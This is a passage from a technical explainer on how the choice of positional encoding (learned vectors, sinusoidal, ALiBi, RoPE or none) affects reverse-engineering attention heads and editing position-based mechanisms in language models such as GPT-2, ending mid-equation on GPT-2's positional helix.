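# How positional encoding design affects the interpretability of language models

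## Attention, order and the ways of encoding position

A positional encoding is any method that gives a transformer information about where each token stands in its input. Transformers are the neural networks behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, and tokens are the words or fragments of words that these models take in and produce. A transformer processes its input tokens in parallel, and attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, compares them by content, so information about their order has to come from another source. Designers can add a position vector to each token's vector at the input, subtract a penalty from the attention between distant tokens, or rotate the vectors that attention compares, using an angle that grows with position. Some models have no explicit encoding in some or all of their layers and rely on the rule that a token may attend only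 to itself and to earlier tokens.

Engineers mostly choose among these methods for accuracy, speed and performance on long inputs. The choice also matters for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network. Many of the mechanisms researchers have identified in language models depend on position, and each encoding puts the position signal in a different place. Such a mechanism may therefore be easier to find, or to change without damaging the rest of the model, under one encoding than under another. The formulas that define the encodings hold whatever weights a model learns, but finding out how trained models use them takes experiments. Few experiments compare the encodings directly.

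### The parts of a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with one stack of layers to process the source sentence and another to generate the translation. Many later language models keep only the generating stack. These models take a sequence of tokens and output a probability for each possible next token.

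For each input token the model looks up an embedding, a vector that it learned in training. The base model of 2017 used 512 numbers per token; large models can use tens of thousands. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts: an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector on its own. If $h_0$ is the vector at the input, then after $\ell$ layers it has become

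$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are the outputs of the two parts of layer $k$. This is the form that Barez, Wu and colleagues use in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability.

Because the stream is a sum, an analyst can split the final vector into the contributions of individual components. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built much of the field's method on this fact in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They also noted that whatever a component writes into the stream stays there until a later component writes its negative. A position vector added at the input is therefore part of the same sum as the token's content, and every later layer can read it.

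An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, eight of them in the base model of 2017. Each head multiplies the residual-stream vector $x_i$ of the token at position $i$ by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. These are short vectors, with 64 numbers each in the 2017 model. The attention score from token $i$ to token $j$ is the dot product of a query and a key, scaled by the square root of their length $d$:

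$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Without the scaling, long vectors would give such large scores that training could stall. The softmax then turns the scores into weights. It exponentiates each one and divides by the total,

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}},$$

so the weights are positive and add up to one. A difference between scores becomes a ratio between weights: a token whose score is higher by 1 receives about 2.7 times as much attention. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream of token $i$.

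Elhage and colleagues observed that this procedure has two separable parts. Queries and keys determine where a head attends, while values and the output matrix determine what it moves from there. The score depends on queries and keys only through their dot product, so one can merge their weights into a single QK matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, and write the score as $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j / \sqrt{d}$. The QK matrix describes which directions in one token's vector raise attention to which directions in another's. In principle, an analyst can read it without running the model on any text. Whether that still works when the model encodes position depends on the encoding.

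In a model that generates text, the causal mask sets the score from any token to any later token to minus infinity, so the softmax gives the later token a weight of zero and the prediction at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. Each block also includes layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. The division makes LayerNorm nonlinear, which complicates multiplying matrices through the whole network. For a given input, though, the divisor is one number per token, and the rest of the operation folds into the neighbouring matrices. Barez and colleagues, like Elhage's group before them, therefore leave LayerNorm out of their equations, an approximation that is usually convenient.

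### Why attention needs a source of order

A model with neither a mask nor a positional encoding cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", however many layers it has. If each word is one token, the first-layer attention score from "bites" to "dog" depends only on the embeddings of those two words, so it is the same in both sentences, as is every other score. The head then adds up the weighted values, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so each word's vector is also the same in both sentences. MLPs and LayerNorm process each token separately, so they cannot introduce a difference, and the next layer receives the same three vectors for either sentence.

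Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, gives the general form. If $X$ is the matrix whose rows are the token vectors, and $P$ is any matrix that shuffles rows, then

$$\text{Attn}(PX) = P\,\text{Attn}(X).$$

Shuffling the input shuffles the output in the same way and does nothing more.

The causal mask breaks this symmetry. The word "bites" can attend only to itself and the word before it, which is "dog" in "dog bites man" and "man" in "man bites dog", so its vector differs between the two sentences after a single layer. If each sentence ends with a full stop, that full stop attends in the first layer to the same four embeddings with the same scores, so a one-layer model would make the same prediction after both sentences. In a second layer, the full stop can attend to the altered vector for "bites", and the model can then determine who bit whom. A masked model thus has some access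 to order without any positional encoding, but it has to compute that order from the layers below.

### Where each encoding enters the network

The oldest encodings act at the input. With a learned absolute encoding the model keeps a table with one trained vector $p_i$ for each position, and it adds that vector to the embedding $e_i$ of whatever token stands there:

$$x_i = e_i + p_i.$$

The formula doesn't relate one row of the table to the next, so any similarity between the vectors for positions 136 and 137 comes from training. The model also has no vector for any position beyond the table's last row.

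A sinusoidal encoding uses the same addition but takes $p_i$ from a fixed formula. Vaswani and colleagues filled the vector with pairs of sines and cosines at different frequencies. For pair number $r$ in a vector of length $D$,

$$p_{i,2r} = \sin(i\,\theta_r), \qquad p_{i,2r+1} = \cos(i\,\theta_r), \qquad \theta_r = 10000^{-2r/D}.$$

Li compares the pairs to clock hands that turn at different speeds. A vector of length 8 has four hands, which advance by 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per token. The fast hands separate neighbouring positions and the slow ones separate distant stretches of text. Vaswani and colleagues chose this form because moving $k$ places along the sequence applies the same linear map to $p_i$ from every starting point, and they expected this to make it easy for a model to learn to attend by relative position. The dot product of two of these vectors is $\sum_r \cos((i-j)\theta_r)$,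 which also depends only on the distance between the positions. But the attention score is computed after the position vectors are mixed with content and multiplied by the query and key weights, so the model still has to learn to use this regularity. Learned and sinusoidal vectors gave nearly identical results in the 2017 translation experiments.

ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases", leaves the embeddings alone and changes the score. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, proposed it so that models could train on short texts and then run on longer ones. For a token $i$ attending to an earlier token $j$ in head $h$,

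$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} - m_h\,(i-j).$$

The designer fixes the slope $m_h$ before training. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, subtracting a penalty from a token's score scales down its attention weight. In the steepest head, a token ten places back has 5 subtracted from its score, which cuts its weight relative to the current token by a factor of about 150. In the shallowest head, the same distance reduces the weight by only 4 per cent, and even a token a thousand places back keeps about a fiftieth of its weight. Press and colleagues also tried letting the model learn the slopes, but that version did not work well on longer texts. The model T5 uses a similar method, which also adds a number to the score for each distance but learns those numbers in training.

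Rotary encoding, or RoPE, comes from Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*. It works on the queries and keys themselves. Each head groups the $d$ numbers of a query or key into $d/2$ pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and turns the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. In one such rotation plane, with $R(\phi)$ for a turn through the angle $\phi$, the query becomes $R(i\theta)\,q_i$ and the key becomes $R(j\theta)\,k_j$. Their dot product is

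$$\left(R(i\theta)\,q_i\right)^\top \left(R(j\theta)\,k_j\right) = q_i^\top R\big((j-i)\theta\big)\,k_j,$$

because turning back by $i\theta$ and then forward by $j\theta$ amounts to one turn by the difference. EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings*, a 2021 explainer from an open research group, puts the idea geometrically. If both tokens move ten places along, both vectors turn through the same extra angle, the angle between them stays as it was, and so does the score.

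The full score is the sum over all planes, scaled as before. Each plane has its own frequency, $\theta_r = b^{-2r/d}$, where the original base $b$ is 10,000. A head with 64 dimensions has 32 planes. The fastest completes a turn about every six tokens, and the slowest takes about 47,000. Within one plane, the contribution to the score is $|q||k|\cos(\phi + (j-i)\theta)$, where $\phi$ is the angle from query to key before any rotation. This contribution rises and falls as the distance grows. Su and colleagues say that under RoPE the dependency between tokens decays with distance, but Li rightly warns that this is a tendency of the sum over many frequencies, which no particular head has to follow.

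RoPE uses the same frequencies as the sinusoidal encoding, but it multiplies instead of adding and acts in every layer instead of once. The attention score is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K\, x_j/\sqrt{d}$, where $R_{j-i}$ combines the rotations in all the planes, so a head has a different effective QK matrix for each offset between tokens. Implementations differ in which dimensions they pair to form these planes. EleutherAI's derivation pairs neighbouring dimensions, the first with the second and so on, while *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a layout that pairs the first half of the vector with the second half. The two are equivalent up to a reordering, but an analyst who assumes the wrong one will group dimensions that the model does not rotate together.

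As Press and colleagues pointed out, neither ALiBi nor RoPE modifies the values. The information a head moves from one token to another therefore carries no explicit position, and neither method adds a position vector to the residual stream, although a model can still compute position and write it into the stream. In RoPE, a rotated key depends on its token's absolute position, but the attention score, which is the key's product with a rotated query, depends on position only through the offset between the two tokens.

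The last scheme is NoPE, short for "no positional encoding". Its score is the plain $q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$ for earlier tokens and minus infinity for later ones, so the causal mask is the model's only source of order.

### Previous-token heads and induction heads

Two kinds of attention head make good test cases because researchers understand them well and the two depend on position in different ways. A previous-token head attends mainly to the token just before the current one. It is a positional head, meaning that it attends to tokens based on their position, regardless of what they are.

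An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise the model's score for that token as the next one (copying). The test is strict because knowledge of English can't help predict random tokens.

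The mechanism Elhage and colleagues found in small two-layer models uses two attention heads in sequence. Suppose the model must predict the word that follows "The cat sat on the mat. The cat".

1. In the first layer a previous-token head copies information about "cat" into the residual stream of "sat". The vector for "sat" now also records which token came before it.
2. In the second layer the induction head forms its keys partly from that record. The key at "sat" amounts to "the token before this one was *cat*".
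3. The query at the second "cat" matches that key, so the head attends to "sat".
4. The head's values and output matrix copy "sat" forward and raise its score as the next token.

The induction head matches tokens by identity, so it is closer to a symbolic head, which chooses tokens that way. Its information about which token follows which comes entirely from the previous-token head below it. The pair is useful for probing an encoding because a change in how the model represents position affects the previous-token head directly and the induction head indirectly. Elhage and colleagues note that models with position vectors in the residual stream have a second way to build an induction head, which is not available with rotary encoding. So even for this textbook mechanism, the encoding affects which algorithms a model could learn.

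Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads may account for most of a model's ability to predict better as its context grows, but this is less settled. Their evidence was strong and causal in small attention-only models, but mainly correlational in large models.

### Tools for finding a mechanism

Researchers use several methods to connect a component with a behaviour. The simplest is the probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's internal vectors. For example, they might train a probe to predict a token's position from its residual stream halfway up the network. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues urge caution about drawing conclusions from presence alone.

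An ablation removes a component or a signal, often by setting its output to zero, to measure what the model loses. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads across 34 transformers. The effects can be quite specific. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) removed the induction heads that copy individual tokens and found that models began to paraphrase text they would otherwise have copied word for word. A separate set of heads, which copies whole words by their meaning, still worked.

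Activation patching replaces an internal vector with one from another input to see how the change affects the model's output. A researcher might save the output of one attention head while the model processes "dog bites man" and insert it while the model processes "man bites dog". If the model then names the wrong victim, the inserted vector carried information about who bit whom.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an internal vector as a sum of a few learned features. Its dictionary contains several times more features than the vector has dimensions. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the total activity of the features, so only a few are active for any one token. Researchers then guess what a feature stands for from the texts that activate it most strongly.

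### What current models use

RoPE is the default positional encoding in language models. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls it a core component of modern transformers for language, vision and 3D data. Li reviewed the published configurations of well-known language models up to August 2026 and found that open models, including the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, have mostly used RoPE since 2022. Earlier models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 used learned absolute vectors. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, is the standard example of a model that uses ALiBi.

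Models that use RoPE differ in how they apply it. Llama 3 raised the base from 10,000 to 500,000, and Qwen3 uses 1,000,000. A larger base slows the rotation in every plane except the fastest. DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5 rotate only part of each query and key. GLM-5 rotates 64 dimensions to encode position and leaves the other 192 unrotated.

Hybrid encodings, which vary by layer, are becoming more common. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a gallery of language-model architectures, reports that recent models rarely adopt NoPE throughout but increasingly leave RoPE out of selected layers. SmolLM3 omits it in every fourth layer. Tiny Aya and Arcee Trinity follow a similar plan, in which layers that attend only to nearby tokens tend to keep RoPE and those that attend to the whole text tend to omit it. Kimi K3 has no explicit encoding in any of its attention layers; according to Li, a recurrent component,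 in which older inputs fade, provides the information about order. The encodings of many leading closed models are undisclosed. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's encoding in its technical report, and Alibaba had not published Qwen3.8-Max's when Li compiled the list.

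## What it means to identify and to edit a position-based mechanism

Identifying a position-based mechanism means finding where the position signal is, which heads use it, and by what rule those heads turn position into attention. Editing the mechanism means changing the signal with a predictable effect and little disturbance to anything else. For example, researchers identify a previous-token head by tracing its attention to a particular vector, penalty or rotation, and showing that it attends to the previous token whatever that token is. An edit might make the same head attend two tokens back without changing the model's grammar or factual recall.

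### Evidence for a mechanism

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) pairs probes with interventions when comparing learned absolute vectors and RoPE in image models. Analyzing a model's weights has a similar limitation. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) uses only a RoPE head's query and key weights to calculate how strongly its scores can vary with position. A head with a high value may still ignore position on a given text.

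For the rule a head follows, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, give exact definitions. Hold the query fixed, and write $s(x, j)$ for the score it gives to a vector $x$ at an earlier position $j$. The head acts positionally on a text if shuffling the earlier vectors leaves the score at every position unchanged. It acts symbolically if each vector keeps its score wherever it moves. In symbols, for every permutation $\pi$ of the earlier positions,

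$$\text{positional: } s(x_{\pi(j)}, j) = s(x_j, j), \qquad \text{symbolic: } s(x_j, \pi(j)) = s(x_j, j).$$

A head can be both fully positional and fully symbolic only if it gives every earlier token the same score. Urrutia and colleagues also prove that, for heads that come close to being both, the variance of the scores is at most the head's mean squared departure from positional behaviour plus its mean squared departure from symbolic behaviour. So a head that looks both positional and symbolic is probably spreading its attention evenly.

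These definitions apply to one text at a time. If all the earlier tokens in a text produce the same key, a RoPE head acts positionally on that text, regardless of how it behaves on others. Urrutia and colleagues measure real heads by swapping two blocks of a sequence and checking whether the attention stays at the same positions or moves with the tokens. Many heads could fall between these two cases, and an analyst would then have to work out how position and content combine.

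Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that a successful intervention does not by itself establish a mechanism. Activation patching, for example, supports a causal explanation only if the patched components cover all the relevant pathways, the patch does not activate a dormant pathway, and the metric captures the behaviour in question. They cite a 2024 experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which patching the direction that seemed to carry a feature changed the model's behaviour as expected, but activating a direction at right angles to it had the same effect. None of the ten interpretability papers that Lin and Liu examined most closely had a section stating such assumptions, but they chose the sample by hand, so it is weak evidence of how common the omission is.

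Knowing where a mechanism is may also be little help in editing it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested this for factual knowledge. It used causal tracing, which restores internal vectors to see which ones bring back a correct answer, and then measured how well edits worked at different layers. After accounting for the layer edited, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variance in edit success. Facts and positions may behave differently, but the result is a good reason to judge identifying and editing separately. Some researchers may care mainly about editing. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which examines whether current criteria can single out one explanation of a network, discusses a weaker standard under which an explanation need only predict behaviour or allow people to manipulate it.

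### The four terms of an attention score

Position vectors and token embeddings enter the first layer as a sum, so multiplying out the attention score shows what each contributes. With LayerNorm set aside, a head in that layer computes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left(e_i^\top W_{QK}\,e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK}\,p_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}\,e_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}\,p_j\right).$$

In *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, Ke, He and Liu (2020) used this expansion to criticise absolute encodings. The four terms are content-content, content-position, position-content and position-position. *DeBERTa* (2020), which describes a language model with separate vectors for content and position, uses similar names. The content-content term covers matches between tokens, such as a verb attending to nouns. The content-position term can make attention to particular positions depend on the current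 token, and the position-content term can make attention to particular tokens depend on the current position. A first-layer previous-token head can rely on the position-position term alone if $p_i^\top W_{QK}\,p_j$ is largest when $j = i-1$.

Ke and colleagues plotted all four terms in a trained BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions. The two mixed terms looked almost uniform, which suggests that words and absolute positions had little to do with each other in that model. They also thought it unreasonable for one QK matrix to handle information as different as words and positions, so they dropped the mixed terms and gave position its own matrices. *DeBERTa* keeps the mixed terms but bases them on the distance between tokens. Ke and colleagues see no contradiction, since a word may have a preferred distance without having a preferred absolute position.

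The other encodings give different expansions. In the first layer, ALiBi gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i^\top W_{QK}\,e_j}{\sqrt{d}} - m_h\,(i-j),$$

which has one term for content, one for position and no mixed terms. The RoPE score is a single expression, which Bento splits into the score without rotation and a correction:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left(e_i^\top W_{QK}\,e_j + e_i^\top W_Q^\top\,(R_{j-i} - I)\,W_K\,e_j\right),$$

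where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The correction is zero when the tokens stand in the same place, and it contains all the effect of distance. But it also contains both embeddings, so no part of a RoPE score depends on position alone. *You Need Better Attention Priors* (2026) draws out one consequence, which is that the positional part of a RoPE score grows with the lengths of the query and key. If a key doubles in length, its positional contribution doubles too. An ALiBi penalty stays the same.

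### Does a preference between two tokens depend on where they stand?

A simple test follows from these formulas. For a given head and a fixed query, we compute the score with token A at an earlier position $j$, then subtract the score with token B there instead. If the difference is the same at every $j$, one ranking of tokens by content applies at every position. If it changes with $j$, the head may give higher scores to one kind of token nearby and to another kind further away.

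| Encoding | Score of A minus score of B at position $j$ | Does it depend on $j$? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned or sinusoidal vectors | $x_i^\top W_{QK}\,(e_A - e_B)/\sqrt{d}$ | No, in the first layer with LayerNorm set aside |
| ALiBi | $x_i^\top W_{QK}\,(x_A - x_B)/\sqrt{d}$ | No, in any layer, for fixed residual-stream vectors |
| RoPE | $x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K\,(x_A - x_B)/\sqrt{d}$ | It can |

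With added vectors, $p_j$ appears in both scores and cancels in their difference. The ALiBi penalty cancels for the same reason. The RoPE rotation remains because it multiplies the difference between the two tokens. With added vectors, a head's preference for A over B could still change as the query moves along the text, because the query contains $p_i$. That effect comes from the position-content term, one of the two terms that looked nearly uniform in BERT.

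The RoPE result is easiest to see in one rotation plane, where the difference between the scores is a cosine wave in the distance. Suppose that A's key points the same way as the query before rotation, B's points the opposite way, and each score has a maximum magnitude of 2. In the fastest plane, which turns one radian per token, A leads by 3.8 when the key is six tokens back, but B leads by almost 4 when it is three tokens back. Exponentiating these differences gives ratios of about 50 to 1 in opposite directions. In the slowest plane of a 64-dimensional head with the original base, A leads by 4 at distance zero and still leads by 3.96 a thousand tokens back.

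Whether a RoPE head has a stable preference depends on which planes contribute most to its scores. A head that relies on slow planes has an approximately stable preference over ordinary distances. Bento's stricter measure, $\rho$, averages the squared size of the correction matrix, relative to the unrotated QK matrix, over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length. If $\rho$ is zero, the head's scores cannot vary across those distances for any input.

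Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, locate the problem in the angles of the queries and keys. Under RoPE, a token's content can change the angle of its key and so the distance at which its score peaks. Their alternative, PoPE, lets content set only the size of each component, while position and a learned constant set the angle. That removes the shift in the peak, but PoPE does not generally pass the test above. If a component has size $\mu_q$ in the query, $\mu_A$ in A's key and $\mu_B$ in B's, its contribution to the difference is

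$$\mu_q\,(\mu_A - \mu_B)\cos\big((j-i)\theta + \delta\big),$$

where $\delta$ is the learned constant. The difference still varies with distance, because the sizes multiply the cosine.

A head that passes the test has a much shorter description. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and room for 1,024 positions. For a given query, describing such a head takes one number per token and one per position, about 51,000 in all, while a complete table of tokens by positions would have 51 million entries. RoPE does not require a table that large, because every token's curve is a sum of the same few dozen cosines, but the analyst still has to read a curve for each token instead of a single number.

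### Positional kernels in GPT-2 small

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, put this separation of content and position to work in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2. The model uses learned absolute vectors, so the separation would be exact in the first layer if it were not for LayerNorm. Apart from a constant factor, the key that a first-layer head computes is

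$$k_j = \frac{W_K\,(e_j + p_j)}{|e_j + p_j|},$$

and the length in the denominator depends on the token and the position together. Gibson replaced this with an approximation. For a query at position $n$,

$$k_j \approx \frac{W_K\,(e_j + p_n)}{|e_j + p_n|} + \frac{W_K\,(p_j - p_n)}{\sqrt{|p_j|^2 + C^2}},$$

where $C$ is a typical length for a token embedding. For a fixed query position, the left-hand part depends only on which token stands at $j$, and the right-hand part only on $j$ itself.

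The approximation works because token embeddings and position vectors in GPT-2 small are nearly orthogonal, and the lengths of the position vectors change slowly with position. The right-hand part is less accurate because $|e_j + p_j|$ varies by about ±20 per cent between tokens. Subtracting $p_n$ keeps that part small near the query, where most first-layer heads put most of their attention.

Since the softmax exponentiates a sum of two parts, the attention weight becomes a product. If $t_j$ is the token at position $j$,

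$$a_{nj} \approx \frac{\text{pos}_j \cdot \text{content}(t_j)}{\sum_l \text{pos}_l \cdot \text{content}(t_l)}.$$

The numbers $\text{pos}_j$ form the positional kernel, the attention the head would give to each position if every token were the same. Gibson compared the approximate and true attention patterns of six heads on 100 texts. The approximation typically moved about 5 per cent of the attention to the wrong positions.

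The kernels in the first layer came in three types. Local kernels concentrate attention on nearby tokens, slowly decaying kernels spread it over a long stretch of text, and uniform kernels weight all earlier positions about equally. A kernel tends to keep its shape as the query moves along the text and depends only weakly on the current token, so we can reasonably describe a head's kernel without specifying which token the head is attending from.

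Gibson then used six heads with slowly decaying kernels to explain what some neurons in the next MLP respond to. Each head averages over so many tokens that its softmax denominator is fairly stable within a text, so Gibson measured the denominators on a single calibration text and treated them as constants. The heads' combined output then becomes a weighted sum over the surrounding tokens, and Gibson could calculate from the model's weights how much each possible token would raise or lower a given neuron. One neuron distinguished Commonwealth from American English, although it had not been active on the calibration text. Across 1,000 texts, the median correlation between the predicted and actual contributions to the selected neurons was 0.95. The method did worse where common words were unusually frequent or rare. For example, it consistently underestimated the contribution to a neuron that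 responds to religious writing on a passage from the Bible.

Gibson's identification of the mechanism is unusually complete. Gibson identifies the source of the position signal, the heads that use it and the rule they follow, and checks the resulting predictions against the running model. But the work covers only the first layer of one small model, and Gibson did not test any edits.

Gibson describes T5's learned biases and ALiBi as "far easier" to handle than added vectors. The bias does not pass through LayerNorm, so the analyst can apply the softmax to it directly, without approximation. In ALiBi, the designer in effect chooses the kernels before training. For the steepest of eight heads, each step back multiplies the kernel by $e^{-1/2}$, or about 0.61. In a long text, that head's kernel gives 39 per cent of its weight to the current token and over 99 per cent to the latest ten. The shallowest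 head's kernel spreads half its weight over about the latest 177 tokens. Learned content scores can still outweigh these defaults.

RoPE is harder because each key has its own curve, so even in a text that repeats a single token, the kernel depends on which token is repeated. Gibson suggests that a RoPE head might attend more to one token than another on even key positions and do the opposite on odd ones. It might even act as an induction head on odd positions and, on even ones, as a duplicate-token head, which attends to earlier copies of the current token. Such a head would violate the assumption, made in much interpretability work, that one can describe a head's function without mentioning position.

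After a preliminary look at Pythia, a family of open models that use RoPE, Gibson could not rule out something of this kind. The even-odd pattern is perhaps the least likely form, because at the standard frequencies even the fastest plane takes about three tokens to make the half turn that reverses a preference. But a reversal every three tokens, or every three hundred, would cause an analyst the same trouble. Pythia also rotates only a quarter of each head's query and key dimensions, and the unrotated ones contribute a preference that does not change with distance.

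### What an edit changes

The same formulas show how predictable an edit's effect is, at least on the attention score. Under ALiBi, the natural edit is to change one head's slope. Cutting it from 1/2 to 1/4 raises the score of a token ten places back by exactly 2.5, regardless of the text. That token's attention weight relative to the current token's increases about twelvefold. The edit does not change the value vectors or any other head in that layer.

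Changing a learned position vector $p_j$ has wider effects. If we ignore LayerNorm, the edit changes the first-layer score for position $j$ by the same amount whichever token is there. But the vector also feeds into every other head in the layer, contributes to the values, and stays in the residual stream, where it can affect later layers. To change only one head, an analyst would have to intervene on that head's queries or keys.

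RoPE allows very precise interventions, since the analyst can stop the rotation in one plane of one head and leave everything else in place. The effect on the score is harder to predict, because removing a plane's rotation changes its contribution by $q_i^\top(I - R_{j-i})\,k_j/\sqrt{d}$, which depends on both tokens. The edit can still succeed. In image models, where separate planes encode rows and columns, Mannes and colleagues removed the row rotations and found that column information largely survived. A head can therefore be a good place to intervene even if it is difficult to describe without reference to position.

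### The limit in deeper layers

These separations assume that the residual-stream vectors stay fixed as tokens move. That is true of the embeddings in the first layer, but by the second layer every token's vector also contains the outputs of attention heads and an MLP. With added position vectors, the MLP has already mixed $e_j$ and $p_j$ nonlinearly, so the four-term expansion no longer applies directly. With ALiBi, RoPE and NoPE, the model's own layers write position into the stream. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models that use RoPE and traced absolute position in their attention patterns to two sources, the causal mask and the residual stream.

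In deeper layers, comparing A with B tests how one head reads its inputs, which may themselves depend on position. If an analyst patches the same two vectors into different places in an ALiBi model, the difference in score will be the same each time. Moving the words themselves may change that difference, because the layers below will produce different vectors for them.

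## Learned and sinusoidal encodings: position as a vector added to each token

When a model adds a position vector to each token embedding, an analyst can start by examining the table of these vectors. In GPT-2 small, the table has 1,024 rows, one per position, and 768 columns. Each row is a point in the same space as the token embeddings, and the analyst can plot all the rows without running the model on any text. The plot shows which position signals the attention heads could use, but finding out which ones they do use takes experiments. GPT-2 small's heads rely on the table less directly than the plot's regular shape would lead an analyst to expect.

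### The helix in GPT-2

Researchers usually examine such a table with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. The first three directions account for about 90 per cent of the variance in GPT-2 small's position vectors. Plotted along these directions, the vectors form a helix, with neighbouring positions next to each other along it. The same plot shows a clear helix for eight of nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five trained by Stanford. The helix is faint in GPT-2 XL, the largest.

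The first and last positions lie away from the curve. Position 0's encoding seems to help produce an attention sink, a pattern in which GPT-2's heads often attend heavily to the first token, whatever it is. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces this partly to the query bias, a fixed vector that each head adds to all its queries. From the fifth layer on, the position signal at the first token produces keys that point in roughly the same direction as this bias, while the keys from all other positions tend to point away from it.

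*Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure* (Wennberg and Henter, 2024) reports outliers at both ends of a table of position vectors from ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, and offers a simpler explanation. ALBERT's first and last positions always hold the same two special tokens, so training at those positions depends only on the sum of the token's embedding and the position vector. Adding any vector to the embedding and subtracting it from the position vector would leave that sum unchanged. This explanation does not apply to GPT-2's last position, 1,023, where any token can appear. No later token attends to that position, but it is unknown whether this explains the odd vector there.

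Adding a position vector to a token embedding could make the two hard to tell apart, so that "cat" at position 3 looked much like "apple" at position 6. GPT-2 small largely avoids this by keeping position in directions that the token embeddings hardly use. About 30 directions capture most of the position table, and they overlap mainly with the directions in which token embeddings vary least. The strongest position directions are concentrated in around 40 of the 768 coordinates, so the sum stores position almost separately from the token. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, reports that the cosine similarity between a token embedding and a position vector is never above 0.15, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction.

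This separation also affects the first MLP, whose input weights respond strongly to the main token directions and weakly to the main position directions. An MLP can mix position and content nonlinearly, but this one seems to do so less than it could.

Learned tables in other models have a similar structure. Wennberg and Henter applied PCA to twelve versions of BERT and ALBERT. In the BERT models, seven to ten components explained half the variance of the position vectors, compared with 164 to 238 for the word embeddings. The position components came in pairs that behaved like a sine and a cosine of the same frequency. In one ALBERT model, the main frequencies were 1, 5, 15 and 49 turns over the 512 positions. A helix in three dimensions therefore shows only part of a curve that has several frequencies.

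### Positional features in a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives another way to describe the same vectors. One SAE for GPT-2 small has 24,576 features and takes the residual stream just before the first layer as input. At that point each vector is only a token embedding plus a position vector, so an analyst can generate every possible input and record how each feature responds.

Only about 50 of the features respond mainly to position, and they hardly overlap with the features that respond to tokens. Most of these positional features cover a range of neighbouring positions, although the first few positions each have at least one feature to themselves. Before the SAE sets negative values to zero, a positional feature's response is close to a sine wave. It rises above zero only once within the SAE's training length, so the feature appears to represent a single stretch of text.

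These features are easy to label, but a list of 50 position ranges doesn't show that the positions lie along a curve, or that one rotation might carry each of them to the next. The SAE was also trained only on 128-token texts, and beyond that length its reconstructions are worse than a random vector of similar size. Positional features activate as if the token were much earlier in the text, and a feature for arrow symbols such as "->" activates on the fragment "leep". GPT-2 has a trained vector for each of these later positions, but the SAE never learned to represent them. SAEs trained on Pythia, which uses RoPE, do not seem to have this problem, so here the additive encoding gives clear features but makes the SAE less reliable on longer texts.

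### How a previous-token head can use the helix

In the three main directions, the helix is roughly

$$p_i \approx c + \big(r\cos(\omega i),\; r\sin(\omega i),\; hi\big),$$

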